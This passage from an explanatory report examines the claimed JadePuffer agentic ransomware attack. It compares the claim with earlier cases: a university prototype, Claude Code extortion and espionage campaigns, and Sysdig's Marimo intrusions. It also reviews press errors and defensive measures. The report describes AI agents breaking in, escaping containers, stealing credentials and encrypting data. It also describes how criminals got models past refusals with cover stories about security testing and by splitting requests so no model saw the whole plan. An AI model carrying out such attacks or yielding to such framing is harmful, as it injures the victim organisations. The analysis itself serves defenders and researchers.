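Nobody outside the operation knows whether AI wrote the July program. Clark thinks the attacker probably used AI, because most people writing such a program now would, but says it is "really hard to tell" from a compiled Go program. Compiling removes the programmer's comments, which were among Sysdig's best evidence that a model had written the June code.

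In the written report, Clark compares ENCFORGE's help text to the way AI-driven attackers document their own code. This is weak evidence because human programmers write help texts too, and Cobra, the popular Go library that ENCFORGE uses, produces much of the layout automatically.

ENCFORGE was already on the attacker's server when the agent tried to download it, and none of the published code from the session creates it. So the agent was using a finished tool, much as a human intruder would. The agent also requested the wrong file name, which suggests that somebody else, or an earlier session of the agent, had put the file there. The operator could have written ENCFORGE, with or without AI, or bought it. Its Windows commands and Apple file types would make sense if it was meant for many kinds of victim.

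It is unclear how much JadePuffer improved between the two attacks. Clark writes that the operator "matured significantly" in a matter of days, and ZeroFox describes a three-week development cycle. Three weeks is roughly the time between Sysdig's two reports, not between the two attacks. Neither figure shows how long ENCFORGE took to make. Its author compiled it with a version of Go from February 2025, so it could be older than the June attack. Antivirus services didn't recognise it in July, but that shows only that it was not widely known.

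The server also held a copy of the Python 3.14 interpreter, the program that runs Python code, under three names. One of them had the Greek letter π in place of "py". Python's developers included a command with that spelling as a joke about the version number, and Python 3.14 adds it automatically when a user sets up a separate working environment. The attacker probably copied such an environment to the server, though Clark sees the name as a trick to get past security tools that look for the word "python". The agent did not use the copy in the recorded session.

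### After July

The agent gave ENCFORGE a label for each run, "gcp_test" for the trial and "gcp_h1" for the real one. GCP usually stands for Google's cloud service, and Clark infers that the operator was tracking this machine as one target in a larger campaign. That is possible, but one numbered target doesn't show there was a second. The attacker's own server was in Google's cloud, so the label may refer to that server instead. The agent could also have made up the label to fill in a required field.

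No other victims are publicly known. The Hacker News notes that Sysdig described one session and gave no evidence of ENCFORGE anywhere else. As of early December 2026, no public report describes a third JadePuffer attack. The operator may have stopped, or may have changed the email address, servers and program that would have linked a new attack to JadePuffer. Companies also often keep ransomware attacks private.

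Sysdig published digital fingerprints of ENCFORGE and a rule for detecting related versions, so other security companies could search their own collections for it. None has published an independent analysis. Srivastav's *ENCFORGE Ransomware* (2026), written for the security company SecPod, reports that the encryption succeeded, but it relies on Sysdig's findings. In October, Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) still described the case for an AI-run attack as based on "a single vendor report".

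## Was it the first attack of its kind?

JadePuffer's June attack is the earliest publicly known case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack on a real company, from the break-in to the ransom note. An earlier case would qualify if the description left out the real company, the ransomware or the agent.

Clark words the claim fairly carefully, calling the attack "what we assess to be the first documented case of agentic ransomware", meaning a complete extortion operation that a language model drives from end to end. To fit that description, an attack must have a real victim, the attacker must encrypt data and demand payment for it, and a model must choose the steps from entry to ransom note.

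JadePuffer itself meets these criteria only on a generous reading. The agent probably did more harm by deleting databases than by encrypting settings. A human also chose the victim and may have approved individual steps. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* goes beyond the evidence when it describes ransomware deployed "across the network" without human intervention, since the agent encrypted data on only one server. It would be unfair to hold earlier cases to a stricter standard than JadePuffer meets.

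Automated ransomware existed before JadePuffer. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread from computer to computer, encrypted files and displayed its ransom demand without anyone directing it against each victim. But WannaCry followed steps that a programmer had written beforehand, so Sysdig's claim depends mostly on the third condition.

### A university prototype on VirusTotal

On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET (2025) found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus companies to check. The company had not seen PromptLock used in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

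The program came from researchers at New York University. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned this two days after its announcement. On 3 September, ESET added a note to its article saying the samples closely resembled the university's prototype, but it still called them the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description is reasonable if "ransomware" means a program, and it doesn't conflict with Sysdig's claim, which is about an attack.

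The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) contains an interpreter for Lua, a small programming language, and written instructions for a language model, but no finished attack code. Once somebody starts it on a target machine, it sends an instruction to a model running elsewhere, receives Lua code and runs it. It then sends the output back for the model to check whether the code worked. If it didn't, the model describes what went wrong and writes another version. JadePuffer's agent corrected its mistakes in much the same way.

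The researchers fixed the order of the attack's four phases. The program lists the machine's files, picks out the sensitive ones, attacks them and then writes a ransom note. Within that order, the model decides some things, including which files matter and whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them. It could not have decided to spend eight minutes looking for a way out of a database, as JadePuffer's agent did.

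For the tests, the researchers set up a personal computer, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files for each machine and hid ten sensitive files in every set. They used two OpenAI models that anyone can download, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified, on average | 63% | 69% |
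| The same, on the controller only | 38% | 48% |
| Runs in which it extracted the files' contents | 90–100%, depending on the machine | 10–40%, depending on the machine |
| Runs in which encryption on the server succeeded | 80% | 90% |
| Runs with a usable ransom note | 100% | 100% |

The paper also reports that the larger model's search for sensitive files succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, and it defines success as finding all ten files. The averages rule out a success rate that high under this definition, so they are the safer figures to use.

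The larger model did badly at extracting contents because it often refused. The researchers worded each request to look legitimate and never showed the model the whole plan. This was usually enough to get the models to comply, without any special technique to get around their safety training. In one run that the researchers recorded in detail, the model refused to read private files, which only made the ransom note less personal. The program moved on to the next request, and the same model wrote the code that encrypted the files.

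The smaller model had more trouble with encryption. Its code ran in eight cases but followed the cipher's specification in only one. Most of the errors were small, such as reversed byte order, and an attacker could have adapted the decryption program to match. In rare cases, such an error could make the files unrecoverable. The researchers had solved the problem of keeping the key by building a public key into the program, as ENCFORGE's author later did. In JadePuffer's June attack, the model also wrote the code that handled the key, and the published code saved no copy of the key.

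Raz and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about $0.70. They claim to be the first to demonstrate a complete ransomware attack directed by a language model, but their demonstration starts with the attacker already on the machine and leaves out movement to other machines and negotiation with the victim. It therefore fails the first condition and meets the third only in part. It did show, ten months before JadePuffer, that a freely available model could write the encryption code and the ransom note during the attack.

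### Extortion without encryption

A criminal was already using an AI agent to extort real organisations in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published that August, describes someone who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

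Claude did much of the technical work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and wrote disguised versions of a hacking tool to get past Windows's antivirus program. It also sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that appeared when a victim's machine started up. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually within 48 to 72 hours. This was a more complete extortion than JadePuffer's, whose published note named no price and gave a Bitcoin address that probably belonged to somebody else.

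The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions. It contained a cover story about authorised security testing, and it listed preferred methods of attack and rules for choosing targets. Anthropic also published reconstructions of some of the material, but it labels them as simulated, so they are only a rough guide to what the criminal typed. One refers to "supplied access details" and to an operator who had switched off requests for confirmation.

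Anthropic has described Claude's independence in this case in two rather different ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted by OODA Loop. Three months later, the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both can be true if Claude took part in every stage while a person told it what to do next. In that case, "end-to-end", which Clark also used about JadePuffer, doesn't mean that the model worked alone.

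This case meets the first condition more clearly than JadePuffer does but fails the second, because the criminal encrypted nothing. This seems to have been a choice, since one of the simulated reports lists encrypting the victim's whole infrastructure among the things the criminal's access allowed. The distinction may not matter much to a hospital whose patient records are about to appear online. If Sysdig had claimed the first extortion by an AI agent, this case would have been a serious challenge to that claim.

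The same Anthropic report also describes a criminal who sold AI-generated ransomware to others. A model helped make the ransomware, but nothing suggests that a model ran the attacks.

### Espionage and the 80 to 90 percent

In November 2025 Anthropic published a second case, which it believed was the first documented cyberattack to run largely without human intervention at scale. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

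The attackers had built a framework that divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They told the model that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then searched networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted data by intelligence value. At the busiest times it made several requests a second.

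Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace and volume of activity but doesn't define a unit of work. Measured by time, the human share could be even smaller. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person's share of the total time would be about 3% if both took their shortest times and 4% if both took their longest.

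People spent only a small share of the time on the attack, but they still made key decisions. In those few minutes, the person read Claude's findings and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. They had good reason to check Claude's work, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

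Klein called the campaign "not fully automatic or fully agentic" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Humans built the framework, which was the hardest part. Klein estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten people without AI.

Others doubted the report itself. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these are traces, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers, that other organisations can use to check whether the same group has attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them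 privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, thought the report was important but wanted to know how often humans had stepped in and where the model had failed.

The missing indicators make the campaign hard for outsiders to verify, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic invented it. Sysdig's report is easier to check because it includes code, timestamps and the attacker's network addresses. However, Anthropic could see what the attackers asked the model to do, and Sysdig could not. Anthropic described humans approving steps in the 2025 campaign, but somebody watching from a victim's server would have seen only hours of rapid activity with a few short pauses, and could easily have concluded that no human was involved. Sysdig may have missed human involvement in JadePuffer for the same reason.

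The espionage campaign had real victims, and a model did most of the work, but the attackers wanted intelligence and demanded no money. The campaign therefore doesn't meet the second condition at all, and the approvals make it less clear that it meets the third.

### Sysdig's two cases in May 2026

Sysdig had recorded two break-ins by AI agents in the weeks before JadePuffer's database attack. Both attackers got in through a flaw in Marimo, a notebook program for writing and running Python code in a web browser. The flaw let anyone who could reach the notebook run commands on its server without logging in.

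In the first attack, on 10 May, the intruder found two sets of Amazon cloud credentials on the notebook server. They used one to fetch a login key from Amazon's secrets store, and used that key to enter a bastion, a gateway server from which staff reach internal machines. From there they copied the structure and contents of an internal database. Clark says this last phase took 113 seconds, and that the case was the first intrusion Sysdig had captured that was driven by an AI agent.

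Clark attributes only the part of the attack after the break-in to an agent. Some of the best evidence is that the attacker used the results of one step in the next. The attacker printed a file that contained the database password, then used the password in the following commands. Clark's argument about a table called "credential", which the attacker copied, is weaker. Clark says nothing on the server had indicated that the table existed, but eight seconds before copying it, the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables, which could have included that name. In that case the attacker didn't have to guess the name, but copying the table would still suggest that something was reading the results and deciding what to do.

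The full timeline also allows for human involvement. By Clark's timestamps, 48 minutes passed between the end of the notebook session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. An agent could have been waiting or working elsewhere, but a person could equally have reviewed the results and started the next stage. The whole attack took nearly 69 minutes, which matches "a little over an hour" in The Hacker News (2026) rather than the under one hour stated in Clark's summary.

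In the second attack, on 29 May, an agent entered a Marimo notebook running in a container and broke out to the host machine through the Docker socket. It read the host's password file and a private login key. It also found a token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, and used it to read other programs' stored secrets, including database passwords and an OpenAI key. Clark describes the attacker as the first that Sysdig had seen use an agent for these two techniques. The attack came about five weeks before JadePuffer broke out through the Docker socket in July.

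Before sending any attack code, this agent tested its delivery method by sending the word "hello" in encoded form, and then "hello" and "world" in separate pieces.

Neither attacker encrypted anything or left a demand, and it is uncertain whether they harmed anybody. The system in the second case was probably a decoy, because Sysdig had planted text on it. The systems in the first case may also have been decoys, since Sysdig could follow the attacker through the notebook, the cloud account and the bastion, but Clark doesn't say who owned them.

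### The cases side by side

| Case | Real or laboratory | Goal | What the model did | What the human did | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware 3.0, or PromptLock (2025) | Laboratory | Show that a model can run a ransomware attack | Chose files and a type of attack; wrote the code and the ransom note | Designed the phases and wrote the instructions; started the program on the target | Raz and colleagues; ESET found samples |
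| Extortion with Claude Code (reported August 2025) | Real; at least 17 organisations potentially affected | Money, by threatening to publish stolen data | Scanned, broke in, stole and sorted data, set ransoms, wrote notes | Supplied methods, priorities and a cover story; directed the operation | Anthropic |
| Espionage with Claude Code (detected September 2025) | Real; about 30 targets, a handful breached | Intelligence | 80–90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Built the framework, chose targets, approved the main steps | Anthropic |
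| Marimo intrusion (10 May 2026) | Real attacker; owner of the systems unknown | Copying a database | Composed the commands after the break-in | Unknown | Clark |
| Marimo container escape (29 May 2026) | Real attacker; probably a decoy | Credentials and control of the host | Broke out of the container and read stored secrets | Unknown | Clark |
| JadePuffer (June 2026) | Real, on Sysdig's account; victim unnamed | Money, by encrypting and deleting data | Did the technical work from exploring the first server to the ransom note | Chose the victim and set up servers; may have approved steps | Clark |

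None of the five earlier cases meets all three conditions, so they do not disprove Sysdig's claim. The attack was new in combining elements that had mostly appeared separately. A model had already written ransomware during a laboratory attack, and another had helped a criminal extort real organisations. By May 2026 an agent had reached an internal database and copied it in under two minutes. An agent with that much access needs only a few more commands to encrypt a table and leave a note, provided the account it is using can change the data. The May intrusion and the June attack may therefore differ more in their operators' aims than in their agents' abilities.

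The claim also depends on how much human involvement the third condition allows. If Sysdig's evidence later showed that a person had approved JadePuffer's steps, the attack would look more like the 2025 campaigns, and encryption would be its main difference from the extortion with Claude Code.

### Why "first documented" is not the same as "first"

An attack counts as documented only if somebody records it, recognises the agent and publishes the finding. Most ransomware investigations begin after the damage is done and rely on whatever logs the intruder left. Encrypted files look the same whether a person or a model issued the commands. Sysdig could make its case because it had recorded the attacker's code as it arrived and had planted text on the server. If an agent attacked an ordinary company in 2025, there might be no such evidence.

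Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, but not what they do with other companies' models or with models run on their own computers. The New York University tests used locally run models, so no provider would have been able to notice a criminal doing the same.

Sysdig also made three "first" claims in about five weeks, on 26 May, 4 June and 1 July, the last being JadePuffer. The two earlier claims were explicitly about what Sysdig itself had observed. The JadePuffer claim covers everything that anybody had documented, which is a stronger claim and harder for one company to check. The timing could mean that criminals had just begun to use agents this way, or that Sysdig had just become good at spotting them. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

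Attempts to find AI in past attacks can also overstate its role. In 2025 a working paper by MIT researchers and Safe Security executives linked about 80% of recorded ransomware events to AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security experts criticized its lack of evidence. Even if the figure had been sound, it would have been poor evidence against Sysdig's claim, because using AI somewhere in an attack is very different from letting a model run it.

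Since July, critics have mostly questioned the claim's wording and evidence. Neither Scholes, who put "first" in quotation marks in the title of Expel's article, nor Brandefense names an earlier attack of the same kind. If there was one, JadePuffer itself may be the most likely source, since Sysdig saw the agent in sessions weeks apart and has published almost nothing about what the operator did in the other sessions.

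## How did the press and the security industry report it?

Most of the coverage retold Sysdig's report of 1 July, and the first reporters had few other sources. The accounts differ mainly in whether they present the attack being the first of its kind as Sysdig's claim or as a fact, and in how much of the crime they attribute to a human. A better description of the human's part was available from 6 July, but several later articles ignored it.

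### From "no human" to "a catch"

On 3 July, Paganini (2026) wrote on the news site Security Affairs, in *JADEPUFFER: First End-to-End AI-Driven Ransomware Operation*, that the attack had happened "all without a human at the keyboard". The Next Web used nearly the same phrase in its headline that day. The wording probably came from Sysdig, since Clark opens the report by saying that ransomware has always had "a human at the keyboard", or at least a human writing its script. The phrase literally means that nobody typed the commands, which the evidence supports well. But readers could easily take it to mean that nobody was involved, and Paganini's summary does say that the agent encrypted data "without humans".

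Both articles appeared before Clark's comments to CyberScoop, so neither could include them. They did repeat from Sysdig's report that the agent had logged in with a root password of unknown origin, but neither raised the possibility that a person had supplied it.

*AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own* (Pal, 2026), published by Digital Trends on 5 July, qualified the claim with "reportedly" in its headline and referred to "minimal human intervention" in its summary. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), published the same day, presented the claim as a discovery in its headline but attributed it to Sysdig in the first sentence.

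On 6 July, Muncaster (2026) attributed nearly everything in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* to Sysdig. However, Infosecurity Magazine's short description of the article for search engines left out the word "claim" and called JadePuffer "the first agentic AI-powered ransomware campaign".

The same day, CyberScoop published Clark's clarification that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers. That evening The Next Web ran a second story, by Constantin, under the page title "AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says". Constantin may not have seen the CyberScoop interview by then.

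ITPro reflected Clark's clarification in its headline, which ended "but there's a catch". The line below added that the ransomware "still needed a human in the loop". That slightly overstates the human role, because the phrase normally describes a person who takes part in decisions while a system is running, and ITPro's article describes human involvement only in the preparation.

The correction did not spread far. On 8 July, TechRadar's headline for Cawley (2026), *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, still described an attack "run entirely by an LLM". Insurance Journal's opinion article about the missing key, published eleven days after Clark's clarification, described "an AI agent alone at every stage".

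The law firm Mishcon de Reya was more careful, writing on 14 July that the agent had worked autonomously "after initial deployment". Its wording is compatible with a person having prepared the attack, but the firm still accepted Sysdig's view that nobody intervened later.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Wording about the human's part | How the headline presents the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Paganini | "without a human at the keyboard" | As fact |
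| 3 July | The Next Web | "no human at the keyboard" | "Researchers say" |
| 5 July | Pal | "minimal human intervention" | "reportedly" |
| 5 July | The News International | "no human directly steering the attack" | As fact |
| 6 July | Muncaster | An agent "rather than a human-driven toolkit" | "Researchers Claim" |
| 6 July | CyberScoop | A person was "still heavily involved" | As fact |
| 6 July | Constantin | "no human directing it" | "Sysdig says" |
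| July, after Clark's clarification | ITPro | "still needed a human in the loop" | "Cyber experts say" |
| 8 July | Cawley | "run entirely by an LLM" | "Experts warn" |

Stories that attributed the claim carefully did not always describe the human's role accurately. Both stories in The Next Web attributed the claim to Sysdig, but their headlines implied that no human was involved. CyberScoop had the best information about the person behind the attack, but its headline stated as fact that the attack was the first of its kind.

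Few reporters quoted anyone outside Sysdig. Paganini, The Next Web's first story and CyberScoop quoted no outside expert. Muncaster quoted one and ITPro quoted two, but these experts discussed what such attacks would mean for companies and did not assess Sysdig's reasons for thinking that an agent had worked alone. Security companies examined those reasons more closely on their own websites. Expel drew attention to the operator, and Truesec questioned whether a person had approved the attack's steps.

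### How errors entered the coverage

The most misleading error is about how the agent got the root password. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a note, written with AI assistance, which says the agent opened the production database with credentials it found on the Langflow server. Clark's report says that Sysdig did not see the agent collect the password. But the report's conclusion may have contributed to the mistake, because it says the agent "harvested and reused credentials, moved laterally", which reads as if the harvested credentials had enabled the lateral movement.

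Brandefense, a threat intelligence company, came close to the same error. It correctly reported that the password's origin was unknown, but then suggested that the agent might have found it while searching the Langflow server. If that server was a decoy, as seems likely, it is very unlikely to have held someone else's working database password.

If the agent had found the password itself, it might also have found the victim itself, and no human would have needed to choose one. Brandefense says that the agent discovered its target during the operation, and cites this as evidence that JadePuffer met its four criteria for an agentic attack, but Clark had told CyberScoop the opposite two months earlier. Brandefense could still have cited other choices the agent made, such as which storage folders to open first.

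Another error came from CyberScoop, which reported that Sysdig had evidence that "multiple models were used in the attack". The article's only support for this is the list of AI keys, which Clark later described to TechCrunch as just part of what the attacker stole. Sysdig may have told CyberScoop something it has not published, but a misunderstanding is more likely.

Reporters also repeated the mistake in Clark's closing summary about the Nacos signing key, which the owner had changed. The Next Web said that nobody had ever changed the key, and Muncaster repeated Sysdig's summary. Paganini wrote that the agent had attacked Nacos by "forging a valid JWT" (a type of login token), then quoted Clark's statement that the agent had abandoned this approach. Nobody seems to have compared Clark's summary with the detailed account.

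By September, Brandefense had published a reconstruction that took the mistake further. In it, the agent forges a token and uses it to log in as an administrator, and Brandefense wrote that the default key was "still present on the target instance". The reconstruction also differs from Sysdig's account of the scheduled task on the Langflow server. Sysdig says the task contacts the attacker's server and ignores the reply, while Brandefense says it runs whatever the server sends back, which would have given the attacker continuing control of the machine.

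Brandefense labels another of its code samples as an illustration, not the real payload. The sample contains comments beginning "I need to" and "The previous approach". Brandefense lists these phrases as signs defenders could look for, but neither appears in any code Sysdig has published from the June attack. A reader who missed the label could mistake the invented comments for real ones, which would be much stronger evidence of a reasoning agent than Sysdig's own excerpts.

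Several writers also exaggerated how much was encrypted. ITPro wrote that the attacker had encrypted the production database, and Insurance Journal wrote that the agent had "encrypted everything it found". The published code encrypts only the Nacos settings. The ransom note's false claim about customer data may have helped to mislead these writers.

### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on the June attack is titled "First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack Targets Databases" and describes a campaign that ran "without human intervention". Both the entry's summary and its explanation of why the case counts as an incident rather than just a hazard are marked as AI-generated. The explanation cites what "the article" describes, so the classification is based on a press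 account rather than an OECD investigation.

The page carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its members. The entry is therefore not government confirmation, although a reader who saw only the title and the OECD's name could mistake it for that.

Errors in such a database can also affect research. The monitor has a separate entry on the July attack, so anyone using it to count attacks or estimate losses would find two incidents recorded as harmful, though one may have harmed nobody.

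### Speed or basics?

Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, told ITPro that the time between the first warning and serious damage "is now measured in seconds, not hours". The timings of the JadePuffer attack do not support this. The agent took 31 seconds to repair one login, but it spent about eight minutes looking for a way out of the database, and Crystal Morin of Sysdig said the whole attack on the production server took about 30 minutes. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24, which helps companies recover from break-ins, was closer when he told Muncaster that an agent might reduce several hours of an experienced attacker's work to minutes.

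Brandefense compares the 31 seconds with two other figures. In a laboratory simulation, an agent went from break-in to data theft in about 25 minutes. In 2025, a criminal set a record by moving from the first compromised machine to another in 62 seconds. Brandefense says that record predates agents taking over such work, which implies that some human attackers were already very fast at this step. An agent's advantage may be that it can keep up the pace through every stage.

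Other people in the industry stressed basic precautions. Renfrow advised companies not to focus only on whether an attacker uses AI, since the stolen credentials and lost data are the same either way. Sally Vincent of Exabeam made the case to ITPro for patching known flaws, and Scholes wrote for Expel that "the fundamentals still matter". Renfrow was also concerned about the speed of attacks. If defenders have less time to respond to intruders, keeping them out becomes more important.

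ZeroFox saw sales of stolen AI credentials and of chatbots adapted for crime grow rapidly in the first half of 2026, but it saw no one selling ready-made kits for running attacks with agents. It considered the agents' code unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work. JadePuffer's June ransom note fits that description, but it is only one case.

### Sysdig's commercial interest

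Sysdig sells runtime detection, a kind of monitoring, and a report about an attacker who works faster than people can react is good publicity for it. Clark recommends runtime detection in the report, and the page advertises Falco Feeds, Sysdig's ready-made detection rules, and invites readers to try Sysdig's product with a security expert.

Paganini wrote that the case for "runtime behavioral detection over patch racing" had become harder to dismiss, which is also Sysdig's sales argument. JadePuffer is a strange example to support it. Patching is a race when attackers exploit a flaw within hours of its announcement, but the owner of this Langflow server had had more than a year to install the fix.

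Sysdig's commercial interest gives it a reason to prefer dramatic words such as "first" and "end-to-end", and to publish the excerpts that best support them. Outsiders cannot check whether the excerpts are typical, because Sysdig has released only a small part of the code and exact times for less than a minute of the June attack. Another laboratory could check if it had access to the full set of payloads.

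But a motive to exaggerate is not evidence that Sysdig did so, and it doesn't otherwise explain the repaired login or the agent's reaction to planted text. Clark also included facts that make the story less impressive: the techniques were old, the source of the password was unknown, and there was no sign of a stolen copy of the data. Five of the report's seven recommendations are precautions that don't require a product like Sysdig's, such as patching Langflow and keeping database administrator accounts off the internet.

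The companies that commented also have products to sell. Fenix24, for instance, earns money from recovery work, and Expel from monitoring customers' systems. Their comments offer useful arguments but no new observations of the attack.

### Has anyone confirmed it?

As of early December 2026, no victim, government body or other laboratory has publicly confirmed any part of the June attack, and Sysdig has not named the owner of the production database. Despite its errors, Brandefense acknowledges the lack of confirmation in a note at the top of its article, updated on 18 October: "No government agency or independent authority has confirmed it".

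More than a year before JadePuffer, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the Langflow flaw. Anyone can check that the Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears in developer documentation and has received payments. These facts confirm parts of Sysdig's account, but they don't show that the attack took place or that an agent carried it out.

When well-known companies repeat a claim, it can look like confirmation. WatchGuard lists JadePuffer in its ransomware tracker but acknowledges that most of what is known comes from Sysdig. Microsoft invited Clark and Morin onto its threat intelligence podcast in August. The show notes call JadePuffer "one of the first documented cases", a weaker claim than Sysdig's, and don't mention any investigation by Microsoft.

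The nearest thing to outside support for Sysdig's account comes from a different attack. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro*, reported on 4 November that attackers had stolen financial data from a group of British schools in September. Baciu investigated the attack for Bitdefender and attributed it partly to an AI agent. This finding makes it more plausible that criminals were using agents in ransomware attacks in 2026, because a second company reached that conclusion from its own evidence, but it cannot confirm what happened on the servers JadePuffer attacked.

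## Which defences would have stopped it?

The victim could have stopped the June attack by blocking internet logins to its database. Securing the Langflow server might not have been enough, because the attacker already had the database's root password and could have connected from another machine. Denying Langflow access to the Docker socket would have been the decisive defence against the July attack.

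### Closing the database to the internet

A firewall can drop every connection to a database server that doesn't come from an approved address. Outsiders then can't reach the login, so they can't use a stolen password. Administrators working elsewhere connect through a company gateway that has an approved address. Clark recommends this kind of restriction along with strong passwords, but a stronger password would have helped only if the attacker had guessed the original one.

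With MySQL closed, the agent could not have used the root password to encrypt settings or delete databases. It could still have reached the Nacos login, and it is unknown whether two of the methods it tried there worked, so the owner also needed to block outside access to Nacos.

A firewall doesn't help if the attacker controls a machine with an approved address. The damage then depends on which database account that machine uses. Clark advises owners never to let Nacos log in to its database as root. Nacos works normally with an account limited to its own tables, and an intruder who steals that login can wipe the settings but not the customer records. This may have mattered here. Nobody knows where the attacker got the root password, but if Nacos used the root account, the owner would have had to store that password in Nacos's configuration.

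### Changing default passwords and keys

The owner had replaced the default Nacos signing key. This blocked one of the agent's routes into Nacos but not the others, so it didn't stop the attack.

Changing the MinIO password would have kept the agent out of the file store and protected the access keys it took from there. It would not have protected the production database, since the agent is not known to have used those keys to attack it.

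### Updating Langflow

The agent's first request would have failed on a server running Langflow 1.3.0 or later, because that version fixed the flaw JadePuffer used to get in. CISA gave US federal agencies until 26 May 2025 to fix the flaw or stop using Langflow, according to the CISA entry reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). JadePuffer used the flaw 13 months after that deadline.

But the update only put a login in front of the code-checking function. Up to version 1.10.0, the function still ran any code that a logged-in user sent, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026). Langflow also has an automatic login setting, which is meant for developers but was on by default. Anyone could get an administrator's session from a server with this setting on, according to Trent's *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026). An attacker facing version 1.3.0 could therefore have requested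 a session and used the same function as before. An agent that readily tries other routes might well have found this one.

On 20 July 2026, Clark was still recommending "version 1.3.0 or later", although IBM (2026), which handles reports of flaws in Langflow, had announced six days earlier that versions up to 1.10.1 contained built-in credentials, a flaw it rated 9.8 out of 10. Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that by 1 September attackers were exploiting another flaw that needed no login. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes two more flaws that affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. In early November, the only fix was version 1.13.0, which also turns off automatic login by default.

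Keeping Langflow off the public internet makes its repeated security flaws harder to exploit, including those nobody has reported yet. Staff can still reach the server through a company network that requires its own login. A company that runs a public chatbot on Langflow can expose the chatbot and keep Langflow's own pages and functions private. These measures don't stop an intruder who has already taken over an employee's computer.

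Updating also doesn't undo an earlier theft. *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, describes a flaw in Langflow versions before 1.7.1 that exposes the key used to sign login tokens. Someone who has copied the key can keep forging logins after the update, until the owner changes the key. CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 network addresses in the second half of August. Clark advises owners to replace any credential that a vulnerable Langflow server could have exposed.

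### Keeping keys off the server and limiting its connections

Clark recommends moving keys from Langflow's environment to a secrets manager, a separate service that gives a program a key when it needs one. An intruder who searches the environment variables then finds much less. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* reports that Langflow itself had weaknesses that could expose those variables, which is another reason to move the keys.

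However, an intruder who can run code as Langflow can usually request the same keys from the secrets manager. The secrets manager still limits the loss if the owner gives Langflow access only to the keys it needs and makes them expire quickly. It also logs requests, so the owner can see which keys to replace.

The owner can also use a firewall to block all outgoing connections from the Langflow server except those to addresses it needs, such as a model provider and an internal database. In June this would have stopped the half-hourly signal and the connection from that server to the victim's database. It would not have stopped the agent from running code on the server, because the payloads arrived as ordinary requests to Langflow and the results could go back in the replies.

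In July, such a limit would have blocked the ENCFORGE download only if the list of allowed destinations was narrow. The attacker's server was in Google's cloud, so a rule that allowed connections to all of Google's cloud would have let the download through. The agent could also have sent the program in through the Langflow flaw, as it did with its scripts, since ENCFORGE was only about 1.5 megabytes when compressed.

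### Denying Langflow control of containers

The agent could attempt its July escape because somebody had made the Docker socket available inside Langflow's container. Clark writes that Langflow needs none of Docker's functions, so an owner can leave the socket out. For programs that do need the socket, Clark suggests a proxy that passes only approved kinds of request from the program to Docker. A program might then be able to list containers but not create one with access to the whole disk.

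Clark also recommends running Langflow under an ordinary account instead of root. This helps because Docker normally accepts requests only from root and members of a particular group. Another suggestion, to stop programs from running in folders that Langflow can write to, would have done less. It doesn't block Python scripts, because the interpreter that runs them is elsewhere on the machine. The container's restrictions also don't apply on the host, where the agent aimed to start ENCFORGE.

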